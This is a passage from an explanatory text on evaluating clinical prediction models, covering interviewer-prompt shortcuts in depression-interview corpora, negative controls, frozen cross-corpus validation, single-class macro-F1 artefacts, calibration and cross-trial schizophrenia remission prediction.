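2. If the answer is no, Ellie moves on. If it is yes, Ellie asks follow-up questions, such as how long ago the diagnosis was and whether the participant still goes to therapy.
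3. People with a past diagnosis are more likely to score 10 or more on the PHQ-8 today, so the follow-up questions are more common in interviews labelled "depressed".
4. A model trained on the transcripts learns to predict depression from the follow-up questions, whatever the participant answers.

Suppose that 30 of 100 participants are depressed, and that 21 of those 30 get follow-up questions, as do 14 of the 70 healthy participants. A model that labels people depressed only when they get these questions has a sensitivity of 0.70, a specificity of 0.80 and a balanced accuracy of 0.75. A subject-disjoint split gives about the same result in every fold. In a clinic where interviewers use a fixed list without follow-up questions, the model labels everyone healthy, and its balanced accuracy falls to 0.5. In a psychiatric service where nearly every patient has a past diagnosis that prompts follow-up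 questions, the model labels nearly everyone depressed, and its balanced accuracy is again about 0.5.

*DAIC-WOZ* (Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez et al., 2024), a paper named after the corpus, first described this problem. Published models tended to score higher when they used Ellie's prompts as well as the participants' answers, and the team suspected that the prompts explained the difference. They trained the same models once on the participants' words and once on Ellie's. A Longformer, a language model for long documents, reached a macro-F1 of 0.72 on the participants' words and 0.84 on Ellie's. A graph network, which links words to the interviews they occur in, reached 0.85 on the participants' words and 0.88 on Ellie's.

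Most of the information in Ellie's words came late in the interview, where Ellie asks about mental health history. The Longformer scored 0.60 when trained on the first half of Ellie's prompts and 0.84 when trained on the second half, the same as with the whole interview. The graph network assigns each word a probability of depression, so the team could see which words it relied on. In one interview it used just four of Ellie's questions and ignored the rest, including the question about a diagnosis. Burdisso and colleagues then exploited the bias. They labelled people depressed only if both the participant and Ellie networks did, and got 0.90, the highest text-only score anyone had reported on the corpus.

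### Interviewer-only models on three corpora

Watawana and colleagues repeated the comparison on three corpora. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over five folds for ANDROIDS and measured on the official development sets for the other two.

| Corpus | Longformer, participant only | Longformer, interviewer only | Graph network, participant only | Graph network, interviewer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
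| ANDROIDS | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The DAIC-WOZ development set has only 35 people, 12 of them depressed, so we can calculate how many errors each model made from its F1 scores for the two classes. The graph network made four errors with Ellie's words and five with the participants' words. The Longformer made eight with Ellie's and nine with the participants'. The difference is one person for each model, which is negligible. More importantly, Ellie's words predict the label about as well as the participants' words do.

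The development scores are also too high, because the team chose the best of several configurations using the same people it reported scores for. On the official DAIC-WOZ test set, the interviewer-only graph network fell from 0.88 to 0.62, just above the participant-only version at 0.59. The Longformer did better with the participants' words (0.68) than with the interviewer's (0.53). On the E-DAIC test set, it scored 0.56 with the interviewer's words and 0.40 with the participants'. The first score is weak, and the second is no better than the roughly 0.41 a model would get by calling all 56 people healthy. The test results still suggest that the interviewer's prompts carry some information about the label, but less than the development scores imply, and how much a model gains from them depends on its architecture.

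A separate check on E-DAIC supports the same conclusion. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Bounded Mental Health Reasoning from Heterogeneous Speech Protocols*, got an AUROC of 0.641 from the interviewer's prompts and 0.647 from the participants' answers.

The ANDROIDS result is the largest, and it is the hardest to explain because the interviewers had instructions to say very little. The graph network relied on prompts about family, work and how the person had spent the past week. The interviewers may have needed to prompt patients more often than controls, or they may have known who the patients were.

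The transcripts could also be part of the explanation. ANDROIDS has no transcripts and E-DAIC has them only for participants, so Watawana's team treated everything outside the participant's turns as the interviewer's and ran speech recognition on it. In one E-DAIC excerpt, the interviewer's side includes "Thanks for watching!", which Ellie would not say. Speech recognisers sometimes produce such phrases when a clip contains little but noise. If this spurious text varies with the noise, an interviewer-only model trained on ANDROIDS may partly be detecting background noise in the room.

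### Removing the interviewer's words

Even if a model is trained only on the participant's words, traces of the interviewer's script remain. A participant who says "I stopped going when I was a teenager" was probably just asked about therapy.

The timing of the turns may also reflect the script. Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads*, described each DAIC-WOZ interview using 24 timing measurements and no words. On the 45 test interviews, a simple classifier using these measurements scored 0.631, the same as a language model given the participants' words and better than a speech model (0.545). Slow replies and long pauses are recognised signs of depression, so the classifier may have detected real symptoms. But 14 of the 24 measurements depend on the length, silences or overlaps of Ellie's turns, and a short follow-up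 question produces a different turn from a long opening one. Kang and colleagues warn that the measurements may partly reflect which prompts the controller chose, and they recommend testing with only the participant's timing.

Ishikawa and Duke gave gpt-oss-120b the full dialogue, including the interviewer's side. They argue that this is safe because the model never trained on E-DAIC's labels and so could not learn which prompts go with them. That rules out a learned shortcut, but the model can still infer from "Do you still go to therapy now?" that the person has had treatment. Running it on the interviewer's turns alone would show how much of its AUROC of 0.825 comes from such inferences.

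### When the conversation turns to symptoms

Even if a model sees nothing of the interviewer, its score may depend on what the interviewer asked about. Ishikawa and Duke measured this in Probe D of their audit. They had a smaller language model rate each chunk of a participant's speech from 0, for no depression-related topic, to 3, for strong and direct talk of symptoms. From these ratings they built a symptom-dense and a symptom-light slice of each person's interview, with at least ten seconds of speech in each, and ran text and audio models on both. For person i, the shift is

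Δᵢ = pᵢ(dense) − pᵢ(light)

where p is the predicted probability of depression. Both slices come from the same interview and have the same PHQ-8 score, so a model that measured a constant feature of how someone talks would give a shift near 0.

The average shift was 0.422 for text and −0.004 for audio. For the 132 people with usable slices of both text and audio, the gap between the two averaged 0.409 over five training seeds. Ishikawa and Duke flipped the sign of each person's gap at random 5,000 times, and almost none of these versions produced a gap as large (p = 0.0002 for every seed).

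The text scores of healthy people must have risen too. The text average covers 275 people, of whom 86 are depressed by the audit's count. Even if all 86 had gone from a probability of 0 to 1, that would raise the average by only 0.313. The scores of the other 189 would still have to rise by about 0.16 on average to account for the rest.

Some of the information a text model uses here is clinically valid rather than a shortcut. Someone who describes poor sleep, low mood and a loss of interest in things is giving direct evidence of depression, and the PHQ-8 covers the same symptoms.

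The model's score depends on whether the interviewer brings up symptoms, not on a subtle marker that people reveal whatever they talk about. A person with a probability of 0.20 while talking about travel could reach 0.62 when the conversation turns to sleep, which crosses the usual cutoff with no change in the person's health. A corpus where people talk about other things may contain little that such a model can use. Where the interviewer asks about every symptom, the model needs to be compared with a questionnaire, which collects much the same information in a few minutes.

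A model that gives everyone nearly the same probability would also have a shift of 0, so the flat audio scores don't show that audio is more trustworthy. The size of the text shift depends on the automated ratings, which Ishikawa and Duke used instead of expert annotation.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a test that a valid model should fail. Researchers keep the same data splits, training procedure and scoring, but replace the inputs or labels so that the model can't learn anything about the illness.

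| Control | What the model gets | Result it should give | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The real inputs, with labels reassigned at random among people | Chance | Information about the test cases is reaching the model |
| Interviewer only | The interviewer's words, audio or timing | Chance | The interview differs between ill and healthy people |
| Silence or background only | Stretches without speech, joined together so that pause lengths are lost | Chance | The room, equipment or processing differs between the groups |
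| Metadata only | Session number, date, site, file length | Chance | Recruitment, recording or file handling differs between the groups |

For scores other than AUROC and balanced accuracy, chance here means the score of a model that gives everyone the same answer.

Shuffling the labels should be the first control because it checks the researchers' own procedure. They randomly reassign the labels among people, repeat every step, including feature selection, and do this several hundred times. If b of m shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, then p = (b + 1)/(m + 1), so 9 out of 999 gives p = 0.01. All of a person's segments must keep the same shuffled label. Then, if someone's segments are in both the training and test sets, the model can still match the voice to the false label, and the high score reveals the speaker overlap. Shuffling can't show whether the model relies on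 the interviewer's follow-up questions, because it also breaks the link between those questions and the label.

If a model scores well using only the interviewer's turns, those turns contain a usable cue, but a model given the whole interview may not rely on it. Researchers can test this by removing the interviewer's turns from the test interviews and measuring how much the trained model's predictions change. They can also keep only the answers to questions that every participant was asked. When collecting a new corpus, they can avoid the problem by fixing the questions in advance. In the interviews for *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations* (2025), more than 550 American adults answered the same five questions in the same order. Fixed questions also matter for models that deliberately focus on selected questions. Zhang and Poellabauer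 (2025) say in *Mitigating Interviewer Bias in Multimodal Depression Detection* that these models generalise poorly to less structured interviews.

One way to check whether a model relies on the patient's speech is to test it on only the silences or background noise in the recordings. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear failure of this check by a speech model trained on the Pitt corpus, in which people describe a picture. The model detected the disease with 97.2% accuracy from the full recordings and 98.9% from the silences. On a Mandarin corpus with the same task, the figures were 81% and 57.3%, roughly what a reliable corpus should give. After the researchers removed steady background noise from the Pitt recordings and evened out the volume, accuracy fell to 82% for the full recordings and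 63.1% for the silences.

Liu's team also tested whether a model trained in the normal way, on participants' speech alone, would use the background. They tested it on the interviewers' speech, labelled with the participant's diagnosis. It was right 83.1% of the time on Pitt and 64.1% on the Mandarin corpus. The Pitt model had evidently learned something that was also present when the interviewer was talking, most likely the background noise.

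The same control on E-DAIC shows why the baseline matters. *All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) tested three sets of audio features and reported weighted F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.74 from the silences and 0.66 to 0.75 from the full recordings. (Weighted F1 averages the classes in proportion to their size.) With every set of features, the first second of the recording, which usually contains no speech, did as well as the whole interview. But calling everyone healthy also gives a weighted F1 of about 0.66, because about three-quarters of people in E-DAIC are healthy by the labels used in the paper. A simpler explanation than a shortcut is that the models learned little from either the silences or the speech.

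**Metadata only.** Liu and colleagues describe a breast cancer contest in which patient ID numbers, left in the data by mistake, were highly correlated with malignancy. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) used constructed dialogues, not patient recordings, and reports that a classifier given only details such as each dialogue's source dataset and template reached a macro-F1 of 0.9946. Age and sex need a separate test because they may be related to the illness as well as to recruitment. If they predict the label, researchers should check how much adding the recordings improves the prediction.

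A control that scores near chance is reassuring only if it was tested on enough people. On E-DAIC's official test set, which has 17 depressed and 39 healthy people, a model with no information would get an AUROC between about 0.33 and 0.67 in 95% of tests. An interviewer-only model could therefore score 0.64 by luck, or score 0.50 while still using a real shortcut. With all 275 people, the range narrows to about 0.43 to 0.57, so cross-validating the controls on the whole corpus is better.

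## Running a trained model unchanged on another dataset

Negative controls can reveal that a model relies on the interviewer or the room. To measure how well it works without those cues, researchers have to test it on people another team recruited and recorded. In *Cross-corpus depression prediction from speech*, Mitra, Shriberg and colleagues (2015) trained models on German recordings from a public competition, then applied them to conversations between clinicians and patients, recorded when the patients entered hospital for suicide risk and again when they left. Some models' scores correlated with the patients' Hamilton ratings and with the order of the two recordings. Without the ratings, though, a hospital couldn't have known which models to use.

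*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes external validation as applying a model as originally specified, without refitting it. This rule applies whether the new data come from another interview corpus or another drug trial. It is easy to break by accident because several steps in a depression model use numbers learned from the training corpus.

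### What to freeze

The frozen model includes everything between the recording and the yes-or-no answer:

1. Preprocessing and feature extraction, including the software versions, the speech recogniser and the length of the segments.
2. Constants learned from the training corpus, such as the mean and spread used to scale each feature, the values that fill gaps, and the list of selected features.
3. The model's weights.
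4. The aggregation rule that turns many outputs, one per segment or answer, into one score per person.
5. The decision threshold.

Scaling is the easiest of these to overlook. A scaled feature is z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training corpus. If a new microphone makes everyone sound louder, every z for loudness rises, and the frozen model receives the shifted values, as it would in a clinic. Recalculating μ and σ on the new corpus removes most of the shift and may improve the score, but a clinic would then need a batch of recordings before it could assess its first patient. The result would also depend on who was in the batch. If nine in ten were depressed, a typical depressed patient would be close to the average and look unremarkable.

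Sadeghi and colleagues avoided this in their tests of facial data. They fitted the scaling, the feature selection and the values for missing data on the training corpus only, then applied them to the other corpus.

Some changes are unavoidable. One of the models that Ishikawa and Duke tested accepts only a limited length of text, so they cut longer answers into pieces and averaged the results. A team should decide on such changes before it sees any scores on the new corpus.

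The team also has to check that no person is in both corpora. DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, for example, share sessions, so Hamza-Cherif and Settouti (2026), in *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening*, removed the shared participants and tested their model on 86 people interviewed by the automatic version of Ellie. The model reached an AUROC of 0.676. They describe this result as generalisation within one family of corpora, since the interviewer and the general setting were much the same.

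Researchers may have good reasons to fit some part of a model to the new corpus, but doing so changes what the score shows.

| What the team fits on the new corpus | What the score then shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How the model performs as delivered |
| Scaling constants, from unlabelled recordings | How it performs once a clinic has collected a batch of recordings |
| Threshold or recalibration, from labelled people | How it performs once a clinic has diagnosed some of its own patients |
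| Weights | Whether the training method works there, since the original model has changed |
| The choice among several models, by their test scores | A best case that nobody could have picked in advance |

Anyone whose label the team used for fitting has to stay out of the test.

The last row of the table applies to some impressive results in *SpeechDx* (2026), a benchmark of clinical speech tasks. For each pair of training and test datasets, it gives the highest AUROC that any of several audio models achieved. In about half of the pairs, the model that transferred best was not the one that scored best within a dataset. A clinic that chose its model by its score within a dataset would therefore often get a lower AUROC than the published one.

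### The train-by-test matrix

With several corpora, researchers can train a model on each one and test it on all of them. They put the results in a matrix with a row for each training corpus and a column for each test corpus. The diagonal holds the internal results, for which no person must appear in both the training and test sets. Every score in a column should come from the same test people.

*VoxEmo* (2026) has such a matrix for recognising emotions in speech, which is not a clinical task but shows how to read one. These are the macro-F1 scores of one speech model on three corpora:

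| Trained on | Tested on CREMA-D | Tested on IEMOCAP | Tested on MELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 0.911 | 0.799 | 0.307 |
| IEMOCAP | 0.768 | 0.824 | 0.247 |
| MELD | 0.866 | 0.816 | 0.393 |

The loss due to transfer is better measured down a column of the table than across a row. In the MELD column, the model trained on CREMA-D scores 0.307 and a model trained on MELD scores 0.393, so the loss is about 0.09. The CREMA-D model's score falls much further across the top row, from 0.911 to 0.307, but most of that drop comes from MELD being a harder test, with its own set of emotion labels.

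This is why a cross-corpus test needs a baseline trained on the target corpus itself. In Sadeghi's study, one corpus was E-DAIC and the other was a German trial with 256 participants, half of whom had a depressive disorder. For facial data that the German team recorded while participants passively watched a phone screen, the AUROCs were:

| Trained on | Tested on the German trial | Tested on E-DAIC |
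|---|---|---|
| German trial | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| E-DAIC | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The German model did about as well on E-DAIC as the model trained on E-DAIC, because these facial features contained so little information about depression in that dataset.

When Sadeghi's team trained on all the German participants instead of 80% of them, the AUROC on E-DAIC rose to 0.70, well above the home baseline. But this was the best result from seven sets of training recordings, and random guessing can reach about 0.67 on E-DAIC's small official test set, so the evidence for transfer is weak.

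A frozen model can beat the home baseline. In *SpeechDx*, classifiers trained on two emotion datasets reached AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75 for depression, against 0.65 for the best classifier trained on the depression data. One possible reason is that the depression dataset was too small to train on effectively, which would have made the home baseline easy to beat.

The other essential baseline is giving everyone the same label. Researchers should report the scores for calling everyone depressed and for calling everyone healthy, because the two can be far apart and the better one depends on the metric. Pattanayak and colleagues trained speech models on English and tested them on ten Mandarin speakers, five of them depressed. Two simple classifiers called all ten healthy. A recurrent neural network called nine depressed and classified six of the ten correctly. Its F1 for the depressed class was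 0.714, the highest in that test, but calling all ten depressed would have scored 0.667.

### Two near-perfect models on other corpora

In Probe C of their audit, Ishikawa and Duke ran the CMDC and ANDROIDS pipelines on other corpora, which they used only for the final scoring.

The CMDC pipeline, by S. Xia, uses text alone. A Chinese language model converts each question and answer into numbers, from which logistic regression estimates a probability of depression. The pipeline averages these probabilities over the interview and classifies the person as depressed if the average is 0.5 or higher. The ANDROIDS pipeline, by K. Daly and O. Olukoya, combines an audio branch and a text branch into a fused score. The audio branch runs a neural network on 32 measurements from each segment of speech, and the text branch uses a language model built for Italian sentiment analysis.

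Each cell below gives macro-F1, then AUROC. The numbers in the headings are the people tested.

| Model | CMDC (78) | ANDROIDS (116) | E-DAIC (275) | MODMA (36) | PDCH (62) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC text | home corpus | 0.420 / 0.468 | 0.238 / 0.579 | 0.265 / 0.672 | three cutoffs, below |
| ANDROIDS fused | 0.400 / 0.630 | home corpus | 0.238 / 0.524 | 0.265 / 0.425 | 0.503 / 0.520 |
| ANDROIDS audio | 0.647 / 0.768 | home corpus | 0.250 / 0.518 | 0.390 / 0.482 | 0.472 / 0.625 |
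| ANDROIDS text | 0.400 / 0.288 | home corpus | 0.243 / 0.553 | 0.265 / 0.378 | 0.424 / 0.468 |

On the datasets they were trained on, the CMDC model had an F1 of about 0.950 and an AUROC of about 0.980, and the fused ANDROIDS model had a macro-F1 of 0.955. On PDCH, the CMDC model's macro-F1 was 0.127 with a Hamilton cutoff of 8, 0.361 with a cutoff of 17 and 0.446 with a cutoff of 24. Its AUROCs at those cutoffs were 0.564, 0.442 and 0.422.

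Some of these tests are harsher than others. Ishikawa and Duke treat the CMDC model's results on English and Italian as supplementary, because the language changes as well as the corpus. They also warn against generalising about text models from an Italian sentiment model tested on Chinese and English. Their main evidence is the CMDC model's failure on MODMA and PDCH, which are both in Chinese. Xia might object to the frozen aggregation rule even in those two tests, having written in a paper's title that this kind of detection "requires dataset-specific aggregation".

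Probe C has no baselines trained on MODMA or PDCH, so we can't tell from it how well a better model could have done on those datasets. For E-DAIC, Probe A includes a text model trained on the dataset's own transcripts, which had an AUROC of 0.647. The CMDC model's AUROC on E-DAIC was 0.579, about 0.07 lower. Comparing that with its 0.980 on CMDC instead would make the drop look like 0.40.

### Models that give everyone the same answer

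Most of the low macro-F1 scores, like the CMDC model's 0.265 on MODMA, are what a model would get by giving everyone the same answer. Differences between such scores, like 0.238 and 0.127, therefore don't necessarily show that one model is more wrong than another.

Suppose a model puts all N people into one class, and p of them belong there. For that class, TP = p, FP = N − p and FN = 0, so its F1 is 2p/(p + N). The other class has an F1 of 0. The average is

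macro-F1 = p/(p + N)

The table compares this formula with some of the published scores.

| Model and test corpus | Published macro-F1 | Everyone "depressed" | Everyone "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC text on E-DAIC | 0.238 | 86/361 = 0.238 | 189/464 = 0.407 |
| ANDROIDS fused on E-DAIC | 0.238 | 86/361 = 0.238 | 189/464 = 0.407 |
| ANDROIDS fused on CMDC | 0.400 | 26/104 = 0.250 | 52/130 = 0.400 |
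| CMDC text on PDCH, cutoff 8 | 0.127 | 53/115 = 0.461 | 9/71 = 0.127 |
| CMDC text on PDCH, cutoff 17 | 0.361 | 27/89 = 0.303 | 35/97 = 0.361 |
| CMDC text on PDCH, cutoff 24 | 0.446 | 12/74 = 0.162 | 50/112 = 0.446 |

Ishikawa and Duke don't publish the counts of right and wrong answers for Probe C, so this is an inference from the scores, and it depends on the class sizes. For E-DAIC, the 86 depressed people come from the audit's own Probe A. With the 66 people whom the corpus's distributed labels mark as depressed, the formula would give 0.194, which doesn't match. (As Hamza-Cherif and Settouti found, those labels miss 20 people with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more.)

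The PDCH class sizes come from solving the formula for p, which gives p = sN/(1 − s), where s is the published score. The results are 9.0, 35.0 and 49.9, all very close to whole numbers, and they rise with the cutoff, as the number of people below it must. In *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used 99 people from PDCH and found 14 below a cutoff of 8. That is 14.1%, close to the 14.5% (9 of 62) calculated here.

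On MODMA, three of the models share a score of 0.265, which is what a model would get by giving everyone the same answer if that answer were right for 13 people. The audio branch's 0.390 fits the same pattern with 23 people, and 13 and 23 add up to the 36 people tested. So the audio branch was probably no better than the others at telling the two groups apart. It apparently scored higher because it gave everyone the opposite answer, which was right for the larger group.

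In Probe C, 11 of the 18 macro-F1 scores match, to three decimal places, the score a model would get by giving everyone the same label. Two more, for the ANDROIDS audio and text branches on E-DAIC, are within about 0.01 of such a score. The audio branch would get its 0.250 if it labelled 273 of the 275 people depressed and correctly labelled the other two not depressed.

The improvement on PDCH from 0.127 to 0.446 therefore came entirely from raising the cutoff. The model put everyone in the same class each time, and more people belonged to that class as the cutoff rose. Balanced accuracy would have been 0.5 at all three cutoffs.

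The CMDC model seems to have classified everyone in PDCH as healthy, although 53 of the 62 people are depressed at the lowest cutoff, and everyone in E-DAIC as depressed, although more than two-thirds are healthy. In each case, a difference between the datasets apparently shifted everyone's score in the same direction, by more than scores varied between people in the same dataset.

Logistic regression shows how this can happen. The probability is 1/(1 + e^−s), where s = b + w·x is a weighted sum of the features x plus a constant b. If everyone's features shift by the same amount d in the new corpus, everyone's s changes by w·d. Suppose s would have ranged from −1 to 1 without the shift, with people on both sides of the 0.5 probability threshold. If w·d is −2, s instead ranges from −3 to −1, and the probabilities range from 0.05 to 0.27. The model therefore classifies everyone as healthy,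 although it still ranks them in the same order.

### Lost ranking and misplaced thresholds

When a model gives every case in a new dataset the same label, it may still rank the cases well but have a misplaced threshold, or it may no longer rank them well. Reporting AUROC alongside macro-F1 often shows which failure occurred.

| Model and test corpus | AUROC | Macro-F1 | Likely state of the model |
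|---|---|---|---|
| E-DAIC faces on part of the German trial | 1.00 | 0.33 | Ranking kept, threshold misplaced |
| CMDC text on PDCH, cutoff 17 | 0.442 | 0.361 | Ranking lost, everyone in one class |
| CMDC text on ANDROIDS | 0.468 | 0.420 | Ranking lost, people in both classes |
| ANDROIDS audio on CMDC | 0.768 | 0.647 | Ranking partly kept, threshold usable |

The first row comes from Sadeghi and colleagues. They attribute the low macro-F1 to training the model mostly on healthy people, which led it to give everyone low probabilities. A model that assigns everyone to one class has a macro-F1 of exactly 1/3 when half of the test group belongs to that class. The test had at most 13 people, so the perfect ranking could easily fail to hold in a larger group.

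The CMDC model's macro-F1 of 0.420 on ANDROIDS means it didn't put everyone in the same class, which would score at most 64/180 = 0.356 there. Its score was higher than the 0.361 on PDCH, but it didn't rank people usefully on either dataset. Assigning people to the two classes at random usually gives a higher macro-F1 than putting them all in one.

AUROC, by contrast, doesn't show whether a model's probabilities are correct. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every probability by 100 leaves AUROC unchanged, although a doctor who followed the new probabilities would treat nobody. They recommend reporting AUROC with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical benefit, and a plot of the probabilities for people with and without the condition. Of the 32 measures they reviewed, only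 F1 failed both of their main criteria, because correct probabilities don't necessarily give the best F1 and it doesn't properly account for the consequences of different errors.

The plot of probabilities is probably the quickest way to see what went wrong. If the ill and healthy groups form separate humps on the same side of the threshold, the threshold is misplaced. If the humps coincide, the model no longer ranks ill people above healthy ones. Riley and colleagues also recommend the observed/expected ratio, which is the number of ill people divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities, and should be close to 1. If the CMDC model gave all 62 people in PDCH a probability below 0.5, those probabilities summed to less than 31. At the lowest cutoff, 53 people counted as ill, so the ratio was above 1.7.

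If the model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are wrong, labels from some local patients may be enough to recalibrate it or set a new threshold. The team then has to test the adjusted model on other local patients. Poor calibration may not matter if the errors occur far from the probabilities at which doctors make decisions. Riley and colleagues used data from 38,642 people to test a model that predicts death after a heart attack, and got an AUROC of 0.81. The model overestimated risks above 0.2 but was accurate between 0.05 and 0.1, where they suggest the relevant treatment thresholds lie.

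If the model no longer ranks people correctly on the new dataset, a new threshold only changes how many people it flags. The team then needs different features, new training data or another model.

A ranking can also reverse. The ANDROIDS text branch had an AUROC of 0.288 on CMDC, so it usually ranked healthy people above depressed ones. For a model with no information, the standard error of AUROC is approximately √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)), where m and n are the numbers of ill and healthy people. With 26 and 52 people this is 0.070, so 0.288 is three standard errors below 0.5. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.712, but the researchers would need CMDC's labels to know to do this. The branch seems to have detected some difference between the groups, but a difference whose meaning reverses between corpora is unlikely to be a sign of depression. The text branch also worsened the fused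 model, whose AUROC of 0.630 was well below the audio branch's 0.768. Teams should therefore test each branch separately as well as the combination.

The audio branch's result on CMDC is the best evidence of transfer in Probe C. It is almost four standard errors above chance, even though the model was trained on Italian speech and tested on Chinese speech without any adjustment. But the same branch scored 0.482 on MODMA, which is also in Chinese, and 0.518 on E-DAIC. The branch may have learned a vocal sign of depression that appears only in some kinds of interview. Or patients and controls in ANDROIDS and CMDC may differ in some similar way unrelated to the illness. Running the frozen branch on the silences in CMDC would help distinguish these explanations.

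For the smallest corpora, even the type of failure is uncertain. With MODMA's classes of 13 and 23, a model with no information would have an AUROC between about 0.30 and 0.70 in 95% of tests. The CMDC model's 0.672 is within that range. The review *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* cites suggested minimums of 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it for an external validation. No corpus in Probe C meets both minimums.

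## Testing models built on clinical records across trials and hospitals

Clinical trials and hospital records meet those minimums more often. They consist mostly of ratings, diagnoses and test results, so a model trained on them can't learn to rely on differences in microphones or interviewers' questions. When several trials of the same treatment have collected the same measurements, researchers can also repeat an external validation many times to see how much the result depends on which data they test on.

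### One method, five trials, four tests

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) tested models across five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. One trial enrolled teenagers, one enrolled older adults, one enrolled adults in a first episode, and two enrolled adults with chronic illness. All five trials randomised patients to a drug or a placebo and used the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), on which a clinician rates 30 symptoms. Ratings at the start and at week four were available for 1,513 patients.

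The team trained models to predict whether a patient would be in remission at week four, meaning that none of eight core symptoms was worse than mild. The inputs were 217 variables from the start of the trial, including symptom ratings, psychiatric history, blood tests and the assigned treatment. Each model was an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of weak predictors, often to zero. For each model, the team tried 400 combinations of the two settings that control the shrinking and kept the one that did best in 10-fold cross-validation.

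| Design | Training and test data | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | Same patients for both | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation | Different patients from one trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Trial pairs | One trial, then another | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Leave-one-trial-out | Four trials pooled, then the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

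Leave-one-trial-out is a form of what Takada, Nijman and colleagues (2021) call internal-external cross-validation (*Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*). It trains the model on more patients and more varied data than any single trial could provide. Here the additional data made no difference to average performance.

An earlier version of the analysis, in Chekroud's *Why Validation Matters* (2018), used 125 variables and a different outcome, a 25% fall in the PANSS score. Accuracy reached 100% in one trial without validation, but ranged from 48.9% to 58.7% with one trial left out.

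The spread across the 20 pairs is a good reason to use several trials. A team with only two trials would have got a single score between 0.48 and 0.61, and could have reported either a failure or a modest success. Even the largest trial, in which 153 of 481 patients remitted, isn't enough on its own, because a model that guessed at random would score between about 0.45 and 0.55 there in 95% of tests. In the trial of older adults, where 24 of 99 remitted, that range is about 0.39 to 0.61.

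The paper's abstract slightly overstates the failure when it describes performance outside the home trial as no better than chance. The average was above 0.5, and three pairs stayed above chance after correction for the number of tests. Remission rates also ranged from 24% among older adults to 47% in the first-episode trial, so misplaced thresholds could account for some of the loss. Still, 0.54 would be no use to a doctor choosing a drug. Chekroud described many such models as "good at predicting the past" in PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024).

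### Why the predictions did not carry over

Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that the patients may differ too much, since people at very different stages of illness share the diagnosis of schizophrenia. But the model did little better between the most similar trials. The three pairs of trials where it performed above chance all came from the adult trials, and that pattern didn't hold consistently under other definitions of the outcome.

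The trials may also have lacked the right data. For example, they recorded nothing about patients' social circumstances, which had helped predict outcomes in earlier work on first-episode psychosis.

The last explanation is that outcomes depend on the context of each trial, such as how it recruited patients or ran the treatment. A model can't learn the effect of anything that is the same for every patient in its training data. Suppose that

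log-odds of remission = b + w·x + ct

where x holds a patient's measurements and t is a property of the trial, such as how often staff see the patients. Within one trial t has a single value, so ct merges with the constant b, and no algorithm can estimate c. In a trial with another value of t, every patient's log-odds will be wrong by the same amount, which upsets the threshold but not the ranking. If t also changes how much a measurement matters, so that w differs between trials, the ranking suffers too. Pooling four trials supplies at most four values of t. Those trials also differ in age, stage of illness and much else, and four trial averages are too few to separate the effects.

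Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, think there is a simpler explanation, that 217 variables were too many for the number of patients. They pooled 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same archive and randomly drew training and test sets of the sizes Chekroud's team had used. Every trial could contribute to both sets, so differences between trials couldn't explain a poor score. With 33 variables (the 30 PANSS items, age, sex and treatment), an elastic net averaged 0.58 and a random forest 0.61. When they added columns of random numbers to bring the total to 217, the scores fell to 0.54 and 0.53, very close to the original results.

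This proves that useless variables could have caused the failure, but not that they did. The extra variables in Chekroud's study were real clinical measurements, and some may have been informative. Within single trials, the same 217 variables gave 0.60 in cross-validation, with far fewer patients than the pooled models had. If the number of variables were the whole problem, those scores should have been worse than 0.54. But Chekroud's cross-validation wasn't nested, so 0.60 is probably too high. Nested cross-validation within each trial would help decide between the two accounts.

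Hieronymus's team also tested directly for differences between trials, by training a combination of five algorithms on 17 trials and testing it on the one left out, for each of the 18 trials in turn. For 16 of the 18, the score fell within the range expected from random test sets of that size. Balanced accuracy reached 0.68 on three further trials, which had no placebo groups and were not used in any training or tuning. That is the best result here for predicting remission in unseen trials, though all 21 trials come from the development programmes of two closely related drugs, risperidone and paliperidone.

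The paper describes the accuracy it reports as far from clinically useful. It also suggests that the model may mostly be identifying patients who start just above the fixed symptom level that defines remission, since they need only a small improvement to reach it. The remission label itself is also less reliable than it appears. For the trial of teenagers, Chekroud's team counted 58 remissions among 182 patients, while Hieronymus's team counted 72 among 156, using the same published criteria.

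### A depression model that worked in nine other samples

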